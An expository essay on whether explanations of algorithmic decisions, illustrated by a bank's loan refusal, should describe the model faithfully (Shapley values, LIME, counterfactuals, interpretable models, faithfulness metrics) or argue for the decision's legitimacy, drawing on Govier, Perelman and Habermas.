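# Explaining an algorithmic decision as a persuasive argument

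## Explaining a decision and arguing for it

Banks, universities and public agencies use algorithms to decide, or to help their staff decide, who gets loans, admission or benefits. People who are refused usually want to know why, and researchers disagree about what an explanation should do. Some think it should describe how the system's inputs led to its output, while others think it should argue to the person affected that the decision was right.

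For example, a bank might use a model to estimate the probability that a borrower will fail to repay, and refuse any loan for which the estimate is above 0.6. An applicant earns 900 euros a month and has two missed payments on her record. The model's estimate for her is 0.9, so the bank turns her down. She missed the payments while she was ill and has since repaid them. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar case to compare kinds of explanation. In this field, the applicant is called the decision subject, and the bank, which is accountable for the outcome, is called the decision-maker.

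Suppose the bank writes to her: "You earn 900 euros a month and have two recent missed payments." Both sides agree that the bank refused her, and this sentence can explain why. They disagree about whether the bank was right to refuse, and the same facts can serve as premises in an argument that it was. The argument is that a person with this income and this record is a bad risk, so the bank should not lend to her. The sentence may be all she needs as an explanation, but as a justification it leaves out the illness, the repayment and any reason for setting the limit at 0.6 rather than 0.95.

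### Two senses of "why"

Argumentation theory, the study of how people reason with one another in favour of claims, has a standard distinction between explanation and argument. An explanation gives the reason for a fact that both sides accept, while an argument supports a claim that is in doubt.

*Argument and Explanation* (Hahn and Tešić, 2023) reviews research on both in psychology and computer science. Arguments and explanations both answer why-questions by giving reasons. On Carl Hempel's account of scientific explanation, they even coincide, because explaining where the sun is today means deducing its position from the laws of planetary motion and an earlier position, and such a deduction is an argument. The difference between them depends on what people already believe. If someone finds nibbled cheese in the kitchen, a mouse explains it, but the mouse is no argument for believing that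 the cheese is nibbled, since anyone can see that it is. The nibbled cheese is instead an argument for believing that there is a mouse.

In *Reasons Why Arguments and Explanations are Different*, the philosopher Trudy Govier (1987) defends the distinction between arguments and explanations at length, using cases in which one succeeds and the other fails. If doctors are nearly always right about which children will catch measles, a doctor's prediction is a good argument that Susan will catch it, but it does not explain why she does, because predictions do not cause measles. Conversely, a dose of radiation that leads to leukaemia in fewer than 5% of people can explain why one of them fell ill, although beforehand it would have been a very weak argument that he would.

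In lending, the cause of a refusal can differ from the facts that would justify it. Suppose a clerk entered an applicant's income as 900 instead of 1,900. The error could completely explain the refusal, but it would also be a strong argument against it. If instead the applicant's employer was about to close and the model had no data on employers, the closure might support the refusal but could not explain it.

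Govier was answering S. N. Thomas, a textbook author who wanted to drop the distinction between explanation and argument because so many passages are both. She grants that some are. One of Thomas's examples is a 1971 report on cable television, which gives four reasons for thinking that the public could still shape the industry, including a history of government regulation and the absence of large vested interests. Those reasons show that the public could still shape the industry, and they also explain why. But Govier denies that one standard can be used to judge both the explanation and the argument. The bank's sentence to the applicant can also both explain and argue, and it can do one well and the other badly.

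The cheese example involves only one claim, that the cheese is nibbled, and people either believe it already or need convincing. A decision such as the loan refusal involves two claims, that the bank refused and that refusing was right. Govier gives a similar example, the question of why Jesse Jackson's trip to Cuba in 1984 got so little media attention. One could answer by listing causes, for instance that journalists saw the trip as propaganda, or by giving a moral or political justification for allotting it so little space. Both answers take the thin coverage for granted, but the second is still an argument because it supports a judgement about the coverage. A justification in this sense consists of reasons offered to show that a decision was right or permissible, and they need not be the reasons that produced it.

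Bex and Walton (2011), in *Combining Explanation and Argumentation in Dialogue*, turn the distinction into rules for a conversation. Each speaker has a list of claims they stand behind. A speaker may argue for a claim only if the other person does not yet stand behind it, and may explain a claim only if both do. An argument aims to get the other person to concede, while an explanation is followed by the listener saying whether she has understood. Under these rules, the bank may explain to the applicant why it refused her. It cannot explain why refusing was right until she agrees that it was, so it has to argue for that first. She can consistently reply "I understand" to the explanation and "I disagree" to the argument.

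The rules also show why a reply can be adequate as an explanation but empty as an argument. Bex and Walton point out that an explanation can be circular without being faulty. An overweight diabetic produces more insulin, which makes him eat more and gain more weight, so the explanation is circular because the process is. But an argument that needs its own conclusion as a premise proves nothing. Suppose the applicant asks why she counts as high risk, and the bank answers that her score is above 0.6. She then asks why a score above 0.6 counts as high risk, and the bank answers that it refuses applicants with such scores. This describes the bank's procedure accurately but doesn't justify it, because it assumes what she is questioning.

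It is not always clear which kind of answer a person wants when she asks "why?". Bex and Walton suggest asking her if the words and the context don't settle it. The writer of a refusal letter can't ask, and has to guess what the reader already accepts. In an introduction for the 2018 edition of her essay, Govier discusses two later views on whose beliefs should determine whether a passage is an explanation or an argument. Gregory Mayes holds that it is an explanation if the speaker takes the claim as settled. Michel Dufour objects that speakers don't have the authority to decide this. The loan case favours Dufour. Bank staff who regard their credit policy as beyond dispute will write an explanation, and an applicant who disputes the policy will find no argument for it. She may also not notice that the argument is missing, and conclude that the policy must be sound. Govier mentions both risks.

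Research shows that the second risk is real. According to Hahn and Tešić, experiments have found that an explanation raises people's confidence in the claim it explains, and that people use explanations to support a claim when evidence is sparse. So a purely descriptive letter may persuade the applicant that the bank was right, even though it doesn't argue for that.

A person facing an algorithm's output may want to understand it or to know whether it is right. *Explanatory Dialogues and Digital Medicine* (Bodlović, Lewiński and colleagues, 2024) considers both possibilities through a doctor who consults a diagnostic system about a 32-year-old woman with dark urine, a high fever and a dry cough. The doctor asks why she has these symptoms, and the system answers that she has haemolytic anaemia, in which the body destroys its own red blood cells. This is an explanation, because the symptoms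 are not in doubt. The doctor then asks why it should be anaemia when acute leukaemia would also account for the symptoms. Now the diagnosis is in doubt, and the symptoms serve as evidence for it.

Bodlović and colleagues argue that most of what the doctor wants after that point is justification. They take understanding to include the ability to draw correct conclusions about similar cases, and a doctor treating one patient doesn't need to know what the system would have concluded if that patient had once been a drug addict. They allow that some variations matter, because a doctor who would reach the wrong conclusion if the patient were a man of the same age has probably misjudged the evidence about the woman too. The loan applicant has even less need for a general understanding of the scoring model, except for whatever would help her with a second application. The applicant's dispute also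 involves more than the doctor's. A diagnosis is true or false of the patient, but whether the bank was right depends partly on the applicant's real risk of default and partly on how a bank ought to treat someone who missed payments because she was ill. Data on past borrowers can't settle how the bank ought to treat her.

### Agreement and good reasons

If the bank's reply is an argument, one can ask whether it convinced the applicant (acceptance) and whether its reasons deserve agreement (acceptability). In *The Social Epistemology of Argument* (1985), Govier insists on keeping the two apart and illustrates the point with a lecture she attended.

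After an eminent scholar spoke on war and religion, a man in the audience asked how his thesis applied to nuclear weapons. The scholar replied that they differ from conventional weapons only in degree, because both kill and the dead do not care what killed them. The audience seemed satisfied. But the reply is weak, because the case against nuclear weapons rests on the number of victims and the damage to the environment, and the preferences of the dead are irrelevant to both. A similar group of adults who later considered the argument found it wholly unconvincing, and the scholar admitted in a letter that he had no satisfactory view on the matter. Govier attributes the reply's initial success to the scholar's prestige and the lack of time for thought.

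The loan applicant could be in the position of that audience. A courteous adviser convinces her that the computer has looked at everything and that the figures leave no room for doubt. But the model had no information about her illness, so she has accepted a reason she should have rejected. The reverse could also happen. The bank takes the illness into account, disregards the missed payments, and shows her that the instalments would leave her without enough to live on. She is angry and rejects all of it, although her anger does not make the reasons any worse.

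Hahn and Tešić ask researchers who test explanations on users to respect the same distinction. They call an explanation good if it should convince a rational person, whether or not it convinces people in practice. Without that distinction, an experiment can only show that one group found one system's output persuasive. They worry that an explanation does harm when it wins trust for a poor system, because trust ought to match the system's quality. They also report experiments of their own indicating that an explanation's effect depends on who gives it, as is already well known for arguments. The same sentence about income and missed payments may therefore be more convincing from an independent debt adviser than from the bank. That is sometimes reasonable, because the adviser has less to gain if the customer agrees.

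Whether a premise is acceptable depends partly on the listener. On Govier's account, an argument is cogent for an audience if its premises are acceptable and sufficient by standards that the audience would, on reflection, think relevant. People in the past who had good grounds for thinking that germs cannot cause disease could reasonably accept arguments that a modern reader cannot. Similarly, a statistical study that rightly satisfies the bank's credit analysts may give the applicant nothing she can assess. But her beliefs about the refusal are not right for her merely because she holds them.

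### Two senses of legitimacy

Acceptance and acceptability concern the reasons for a decision, while legitimacy concerns the decision itself. The word "legitimacy" likewise has two senses, one empirical and one normative. *What is legitimate decision support?* (Meinard and Tsoukiàs, 2022) distinguishes the criteria people in fact use to judge something legitimate from the criteria they should use. A decision has perceived legitimacy if people believe it was rightfully made, and normative legitimacy if it actually was.

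Technical quality does not guarantee that people will believe a decision is legitimate. Around 1970 the New York fire department commissioned the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to work out where fire stations should go. Meinard and Tsoukiàs call the project a technical success, but it set off disputes with politicians and trade unions that drastically reduced its effect. People's belief that a decision is legitimate does not guarantee that it is. Meinard and Tsoukiàs imagine a majority vote that deprives a minority of education and health insurance. Many citizens might think the vote settles the matter, but anyone who judges a decision by its results will call this one illegitimate, however many people voted for it.

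A loan refusal can have perceived legitimacy without normative legitimacy, or the reverse. A fault in a bank's database might add missed payments to the records of people who never missed any. If the applicants refused as a result don't know about the fault and trust that the bank treated them properly, their refusals have perceived legitimacy but not normative legitimacy. Another bank may check its data, hear each applicant's circumstances and apply a defensible policy, while the people it refuses remain sure that a machine rejected their applications for no reason.

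Good reasons for a decision do not guarantee that it was made rightfully. If a loan officer refuses an applicant out of spite, nobody would say that he made the decision rightfully, even if there were excellent reasons for refusing her. Perceived legitimacy is also harder to measure than it looks. As Meinard and Tsoukiàs observe, people often have no view on whether something is legitimate until a researcher asks them, and irrelevant information may then change the view they form.

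### Four views of what the applicant should get

There are four main positions on what the bank owes the applicant. The first is that it owes her a descriptive explanation, an account of how the system arrived at 0.9, perhaps by feature attribution (dividing the score into a contribution from each input). This succeeds if it is true of the system. The second, held by Tajouri and colleagues with support from the philosophers Chaïm Perelman and Jürgen Habermas, is that the bank owes her an argumentative explanation, which they call "justification". This is an argument addressed to her, and it succeeds if she comes to find the decision legitimate. The third is that the bank owes her reasons that meet public norms, whether or not she agrees. *Justifiability and AI* (2026) defends a version on which a justification needs only normative reasons, those that count in favour of a decision, and not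 the motivating reasons behind it. For credit scoring, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) calls for the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, joined in a logical chain that the bank can present to the applicant and to supervisors. The fourth position gives priority to contestation, meaning a challenge that can get the decision reviewed or reversed. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026), an applicant who maintains that she would have repaid looks for evidence, such as false data about her, that would give the bank grounds to change its answer. The third and fourth positions are often combined. Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer, for example, whose view *Record Sufficiency* (2026) summarises, make justifiability and contestability the key requirements for legitimacy.

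These positions differ on three questions. If the applicant accepts the bank's reasons, is that evidence that the decision was legitimate, or only that the bank was persuasive? Can the bank try to persuade her and still be faithful, meaning that what it tells her matches what its system did? And which of these things does the law require the bank to provide?

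## The view that an explanation should describe the system accurately

People who think the bank owes the applicant a descriptive explanation treat the explanation as a report, which is good if it is true. They think the bank should tell her how its model arrived at 0.9 because it can find out and she can't. If the bank writes that her missed payments raised her score more than her low income did, anyone with access to the model can check this by running it with and without each factor. The result doesn't depend on whether she finds the explanation convincing.

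An early paper behind this view, Herman's *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017), warned researchers against judging explanation methods by how users respond to them. People trust models that match their expectations. If a user has a mistaken idea of how lenders judge risk, explanations that repeat the mistake can score well in a user study, and researchers will then copy the methods that produced them. Herman proposed two steps. The researcher first produces the most accurate explanation that a given format allows, for example a decision tree 40 levels deep, and checks it against the model. She then cuts the tree to 10 levels for the reader.

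Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argued that people can't judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also argued that an explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful. They imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

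In the experiments in *HIVE* (2021), on explanations of image classifiers, participants found 60% of the explanations convincing even when the model's prediction was wrong. An explanation of a wrong prediction can still describe the model accurately, so the participants did not necessarily believe anything false about how it worked. But their approval was poor evidence that the prediction was right.

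### Dividing the score among the inputs

If the bank's model combines hundreds of decision trees, nobody can tell how it reached a score of 0.9 just by inspecting it. The bank can still compute a post-hoc explanation by applying a separate method after the decision. The best-known methods divide the score among the inputs.

Suppose the model gives a typical applicant a score of 0.4. Changing only the income to match our applicant's low income raises the score to 0.5. Changing only the missed payments raises it to 0.7, and changing both raises it to 0.9. Together the two facts raise the score by 0.5, but the share due to each depends on which is changed first. Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, average each fact's contribution over every possible order.

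| Order | Low income adds | Missed payments add |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Missed payments first | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 | 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The contributions sum to 0.5, which is exactly the gap between 0.4 and 0.9. For any number of inputs, the contribution of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

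Here $F$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is a group of inputs that does not include $i$, and $f(S)$ is the score when only the inputs in $S$ have the applicant's values. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$. With two inputs, this share is always one half.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned this into a widely used method called SHAP. They proved that, among methods that add up one number per input, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the numbers plus the starting value equal the model's score, an absent input gets zero, and an input's number never falls when the model changes in a way that keeps or increases that input's effect.

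The theorem does not determine what the applicant should be compared with. In the table, the starting point is a typical applicant. Suppose the bank instead compares her with someone who also earns 900 euros a month but has never missed a payment. That person scores 0.5 and gets the loan. Income now contributes nothing, because it is the same for both, and the missed payments contribute 0.4. These numbers also add up exactly. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that an exact sum shows only that the method has accounted for the chosen comparison, not that the comparison was appropriate.

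Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, suggest how a lender might choose a reference profile. They study the notices that US creditors must send to people they refuse, and a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed for writing them. The procedure uses Shapley values and allows several reference profiles, but its worked illustration uses a very favourable one. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the approval threshold. A notice is meant to explain why the lender refused an applicant rather than approving her, and to show her where she fell short. Comparing her with someone who only just qualified does this better than comparing her with an ideal customer.

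### Local surrogates and counterfactuals

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced another post-hoc method, LIME. It makes many altered copies of the applicant's file, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to the copies closest to the original. It then fits a simple model to the results, usually a linear one with few terms. The simple model is called a local surrogate, and its coefficients are the explanation.

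The loan example has only two facts to alter, so four files are enough. If the applicant's own file has a weight of 1, each file with one change a weight of ½, and the file with both changes a weight of ¼, the best-fitting linear model adds about 0.17 for the low income and 0.37 for the missed payments. It gives her a score of 0.89, while her actual score is 0.9. With equal weights, the coefficients would be the same as the Shapley values, 0.15 and 0.35, but the linear model would give her a score of 0.875. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's weights are chosen by rough judgement, and they derive a weighting that reproduces the Shapley values and the score exactly.

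A surrogate describes the model only in the applicant's neighbourhood. *Justifiability and AI* gives the example of two imaginary loan applicants, Steve and Stacey, who would get different coefficients from the same model. A straight line can touch a curve at one point, but it can't follow the curve everywhere. The paper concludes that LIME rationalises the decision instead of explaining it. That seems too strong, since the slope of a curve at one point is a fact about the curve, and Steve asked about his own case. But the criticism holds if the bank presents Steve's coefficients as its general lending rule. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the applicant, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the altered copies and telling the user the result.

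A counterfactual explanation states what would have changed the outcome and leaves out contributions. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of someone who earns £30,000, was refused a loan, and would have got it with £45,000. In our case the bank could write: "Without the missed payments your score would have been 0.5, and we would have granted the loan." Her income has a Shapley value of 0.15, but with a typical income and the same missed payments, she would have scored 0.7 and the bank would still have refused.

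Wachter and colleagues want counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. They look for the smallest change that would lead to the desired outcome, but they concede that the smallest change isn't always the most useful one to mention. The applicant, for example, can't undo her missed payments, so she may learn more from several counterfactuals, including some about things she can still change.

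Whether a counterfactual is true also depends only on the model. Wachter and colleagues imagine someone who thinks a man is trustworthy because he is a Capricorn. Telling them "If he were not a Capricorn, you would not trust him" would describe their beliefs correctly, even though star signs have nothing to do with trustworthiness.

### Models that people can read

All these methods are for models that nobody can read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations shouldn't use such models for important decisions. Suppose the bank's whole model is this rule: start at 0.4, add 0.1 for a low income, add 0.3 for missed payments, and add another 0.1 if both apply. It produces the same four scores as before, but the applicant can now see the extra penalty for the combination, which the Shapley values hide by assigning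 half of it to each fact. She can also see that the rule makes no allowance for illness.

Rudin's main argument is that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it matched the original model in every case, the bank could use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of applicants is wrong for the other 10%, and an applicant cannot tell which group she is in.

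An explanation can closely match a system's outputs without being faithful to how the system works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model fitted to the scores can use race to predict them even if the tool itself doesn't use it. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not use race.

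Researchers disagree about whether readable models are less accurate. Rudin calls the trade-off between readability and accuracy a myth for data with meaningful, well-organised inputs. She says she has never met a high-stakes problem that required a black box, even though her work has included financial risk. Research on credit scoring is less encouraging. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) starts from a 2015 comparison of 41 methods, in which ensembles (combinations of many models) consistently gained 3 to 5 points of AUC. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen good borrower, so the ensembles ranked about 3 to 5 more of every 100 such pairs correctly.

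The size of the gap also depends on the data and on which readable model one tries. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets, scoring each model from 0 to 1. The best black box beats logistic regression by only 0.716 to 0.701 on one dataset but by 0.638 to 0.224 on another. A newer kind of interpretable network nearly closes the gap on that second dataset, with a score of 0.634, but trails by 0.878 to 0.942 on a third. A bank therefore has to build a readable model and compare it with a black box to find out whether it performs worse.

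Models with a simple structure can also be hard to read. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) points out that rule lists and decision trees get harder to follow as they grow. Jacovi and Goldberg add that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs checking. Researchers had regarded attention weights, which indicate the words a language model draws on most, as a built-in explanation until several studies in 2019 cast doubt on them.

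### How researchers measure faithfulness

If people can't recognise a faithful explanation by looking at it, researchers have to test it against the model. They usually remove the inputs that the explanation presents as important and measure how the model's score changes. Two common measures are comprehensiveness, the drop in the score when those inputs are removed, and sufficiency, the drop when only those inputs are kept. A faithful explanation should have a high value for comprehensiveness and a low value for sufficiency.

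Suppose an explanation names only the missed payments. If we reset them to the typical value, the score falls from 0.9 to 0.5, so comprehensiveness is 0.4. If we keep them and reset the income, the score falls to 0.7, so sufficiency is 0.2. For an explanation that names only the low income, comprehensiveness is 0.2 and sufficiency is 0.4. The missed payments are therefore the better explanation on both measures.

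Shanklin and colleagues compare eight measures and prove that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third measure called infidelity can each rank two explanations in the opposite order from the others. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the change in the score that an attribution predicts and the actual change. In the loan example, which attribution is more accurate depends on whether we reset the facts separately or together. The Shapley values are 0.15 for income and 0.35 for the missed payments, and a second attribution gives 0.2 and 0.4. If we reset one fact at a time, the score falls by 0.2 for income and by 0.4 for the missed payments, so the second attribution is exactly right and the Shapley values are each 0.05 too low. If we reset both facts at once, the score falls by 0.5, which is exactly the sum of the Shapley values, while the second attribution's sum is 0.1 too high.

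Checking whether the contributions add up to the score does not help much, because methods designed to add up pass that test trivially, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes. Contributions that add up can also be uninformative. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs models for which exactly computed SHAP scores are zero for an input that matters to the prediction and above zero for inputs that don't.

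Removing an input also requires replacing it with something. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images, deleting the most important pixels first and measuring how fast the model's confidence fell. The ranking of the methods depended on what replaced the pixels, such as zeros, an average or random noise. They proved that this happens even with a linear model, where one group of methods is optimal if the replacement is zero and another if it is noise. Replacements that removed information thoroughly also tended to produce images unlike any in the training data. A drop in confidence may then be due to the unfamiliar image rather than the importance of the missing pixels. The same could happen with a loan file if a test combined a very high income with a record that no high earner has.

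*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only for a stated set of changes to the input, within a stated margin of error, and only if the model's training prepared it for inputs changed in those ways. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) tests measures of faithfulness by counting how often each one scores an explanation known to be faithful higher than one known to be unfaithful. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter et al., 2026) treats tests of this kind as complementary evidence, not as a definitive measure.

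Results are mixed on tabular data, the kind that banks use, where each case is a row in a table. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, tested LIME, a version of SHAP and a simpler removal method on 32 datasets. Explanation quality seemed to depend mainly on the data and was not always related to how well the model predicted, so a bank can't assume that an accurate model's explanations are good. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), explanations failed a faithfulness test 6% of the time on Californian house prices but 20% to 26% of the time on wine quality, where the 11 chemical inputs are correlated. Facts about a borrower's finances are often correlated too. *How Simple Can It Get?* cites a finding that explanations of credit scores become less stable as the two outcomes become more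 unequal in number, which is a further difficulty if few borrowers default.

Jacovi and Goldberg thought that a perfectly faithful explanation would probably never be found, and wanted faithfulness to be judged by degree instead. Shanklin and colleagues explain why even a degree is hard to assign. An explanation that lists "missed payments" could mean that the score depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. These are different claims, and the right test depends on what the explanation is for.

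They illustrate this with a refused applicant who has four facts raising her risk score. A short credit history and heavy use of her credit limit together add 4 points, but neither adds anything alone. A late payment adds 3 points, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 points each to the credit history and the credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons will name the late payment and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower her score by the full 4 points. If the figure for credit use were a mistake, the notice would give her no reason to check it. Ranking facts by the effect of changing each one alone does not always work either, because when either of two facts is enough to trigger a penalty, changing only one has no effect.

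These disputes weaken the claim that a description is simply true or false, because someone first has to decide what it should describe. But they do not make the applicant's approval a better test. Once the bank has chosen the comparison and said what its numbers mean, whether they are right depends on how the model behaves.

### Why the cut-off is 0.6

Critics of the descriptive view object that its explanations take the bank's policy for granted, a problem that better measurement can't fix. Like the bank's one-sentence letter, the Shapley values, the surrogate, the counterfactual and the readable rule don't explain why the cut-off is 0.6 or why missed payments should count against the applicant. Tajouri and colleagues therefore distinguish justification from explanation. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* says that technical explanations can create a "regulatory fiction",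 in which a lender formally complies with transparency rules while the consumer learns nothing she can use. *When is explainable AI useful?* (2025) goes further and argues that none of the explanations these methods offer are ethically useful.

Defenders can reply that the cut-off is a policy chosen by the bank's managers, and that they, or the legislators who regulate them, should answer for it. A description of the model isn't meant to justify the cut-off, but it lets people see what they can question. Rudin argues that possible unfairness is much easier to detect and debate when the model is readable, and that a readable model shows what was left out. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

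*Justifiability and AI* gives an example that supports this reply, although the paper uses it to show that understanding a system isn't enough for trusting it. An algorithm allocates donated organs by sensible criteria, except that it lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Anyone who learns of this rule will trust the algorithm less. That is a reason to want the description, since without it nobody would know there was anything to object to.

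The claim that these explanations are never ethically useful also looks too strong. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses a made-up loan model in which a man with a good credit record has a 90% chance of approval and a woman with the same record has an 18% chance. With a bad record, the man's chance is 4.5% and the woman's is zero. If all four kinds of applicant are equally common, the Shapley formula shows that being a woman lowers the chance of the woman with the good record by about 28 percentage points, while her record raises it by about 17. She can learn from this that she has grounds for a complaint, even though it doesn't explain what is wrong with discrimination. But she can learn this only if the explanation is faithful, as the dispute over COMPAS shows.

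How much the reply helps our applicant depends on how much the bank describes. The full rule would show her that illness plays no part in the score. A letter that names her income and missed payments would not show this, and even a complete list of Shapley values would leave out the cut-off. US lenders don't have to provide more than such a letter. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the official interpretation of the lending rules requires the stated reasons to be accurate but doesn't require creditors to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

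## The view that an explanation must win the recipient's acceptance

A bank can truthfully tell an applicant which facts raised her score without giving her any reason to think those facts should count against her. Tajouri and colleagues think the bank owes her such a reason, and that she should be able to accept it. They hold that people will accept algorithmic decisions only if the decisions seem justified to them.

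Part of the motive for this view is practical. Most systems called "decision tools" only make recommendations, which staff can follow or ignore, so a system achieves little unless staff use it and the people affected accept the results. The view also has a philosophical basis in a theory of rhetoric and a theory of social action.

### Arguing for an audience

In *The New Rhetoric*, published in French in 1958, Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca set out to describe how people reason in law, politics and philosophy, where they can seldom prove anything as a mathematician would. They contrast demonstration with argumentation. A demonstration applies fixed rules to axioms, and anyone can check the steps mechanically. The logician doesn't ask where the axioms come from or who will read the proof. Argumentation aims at the adherence of an audience, which means getting people to accept a claim or hold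 it more firmly. Whether they do depends on what they already believe, so an arguer has to take the audience into account.

The bank can demonstrate that its own rule required it to refuse our applicant, since the rule is to refuse anyone with a score above 0.6 and her score is 0.9. She can check every step and still object because she doubts the rule. The bank could derive the rule from a further premise, such as that a limit of 0.6 keeps its losses within its budget, but she could doubt whether that is a good enough reason to turn her away. According to Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca, argument becomes unavoidable once one party questions a proof or the parties disagree about its relevance to their problem. The bank then has to start from something she accepts.

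Arguing with someone also shows her respect. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca observe that anyone who tries to convince another person concedes that his word alone doesn't settle the matter. People who want to matter to others want to be reasoned with, not given orders. Much of the view's moral appeal comes from this respect. A bank that writes "Your application was unsuccessful and our decision is final" is giving an order. If it argued for its decision instead, it would be treating the applicant's agreement as worth having. But a bank can show this respect and still fail to convince her, so respect is a stronger reason for a duty to argue than for a duty to convince.

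They define an audience as the people the speaker wants to influence, who may not be the people he addresses. A member of the British parliament formally addresses the Speaker of the House while trying to persuade the chamber and the country. Similarly, a bank may send a letter to an applicant but write it for a regulator who might later inspect it. On this definition, the applicant isn't the letter's audience, and it would convince her only by accident.

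A letter written for both readers can also backfire, because the same reason may count for the decision with one and against it with the other. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca mention someone who recommends a measure because it will reduce social tension, which sets everyone who wants unrest against the measure. "We refused you to protect you from debt" might please a regulator and infuriate an applicant who thinks she can judge her own finances.

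They call an argument persuasive if the arguer claims it is valid only for a particular audience, and convincing if the arguer claims that every rational being would accept it. "You told us that keeping your flat matters most to you, and this loan would put it at risk" is persuasive in this sense. "Lenders should not make loans that borrowers can't repay" is meant to be convincing. The distinction does not depend on how firmly the listener ends up agreeing.

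Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca call all rational beings together the universal audience. Nobody can survey this audience, so each arguer imagines it from what he knows of other people, trying to look past the disagreements he is aware of. Its agreement is a matter of right rather than of fact, in that he thinks everyone who understood his reasons would have to accept them. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca rely on this idea but are wary of it, because what people regard as obvious has changed greatly over history and an arguer who fails to convince someone can always dismiss him as stupid or abnormal. They say this becomes ridiculous when the people dismissed are too numerous or too intelligent. Specialists run a related risk when they treat their colleagues as the universal audience. A bank's credit analysts, for example, may be sure that any reasonable person would accept the 0.6 limit when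 they have defended it only to one another.

The theory does not measure an argument's worth by its effect, although people often read it that way. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca consider whether an argument's force is simply its effect on listeners, which would make the subject a branch of experimental psychology. They decline to define it this way because they doubt that laboratory methods can determine the value of arguments in law or philosophy. They say that anyone who judges an argument by the minds it has won must consider the quality of those minds. They also limit their subject to persuasion through language that the audience takes as communication, which excludes music, stage lighting and wordless rewards. A bank that put a voucher in the envelope to calm an applicant would therefore not be making an argument, though it might gain her goodwill.

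### Communicative and strategic action

The other source is the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, author of *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas (1929—2026)* credits him with a "communicative turn" in Critical Theory, the social philosophy of the Frankfurt School. His main distinction comes from earlier work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* describes it as one between "work", in which people choose efficient means to their ends, and "interaction", in which they coordinate their actions through norms they agree on. He objected to treating practical questions about how to live as technical problems. A bank makes this mistake if an applicant asks whether her illness should count against her and the bank answers with the model's error rate.

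Someone acts strategically when he chooses efficient means of getting another person to do what he wants, for instance by threatening her, paying her or showing her only the evidence that suits him. In communicative action, people try to reach a free agreement on the merits of what each of them says. Communicative action also has a goal, as when a bank sincerely wants an applicant to agree. It differs from strategic action because the speaker lets the outcome depend on reasons that the other person can assess.

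According to Habermas, anyone who seriously asserts something claims that it is true, that he is right to say it under the norms that apply, and that he means it. He must be ready to defend each claim if the listener challenges it. Suppose the bank writes, "We refused you because your two missed payments make it likely that you would not repay." The applicant can dispute the statement's truth, perhaps because she missed only one payment. She can dispute its rightness because she thinks a lender shouldn't count payments missed during illness. Or she can doubt its sincerity because she suspects the bank has quietly stopped lending in her district.

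A faithful descriptive explanation helps with two of these challenges, truth and sincerity, because it shows whether the missed payments really affected her score. It can't show that the bank was entitled to count them.

Habermas also holds that understanding a statement includes knowing what kind of reasons could support it. This makes explaining and justifying more closely connected than they are in Bex and Walton's rules for dialogue. If the applicant has no idea what would show that someone is a bad risk, she doesn't fully understand the statement that she is one.

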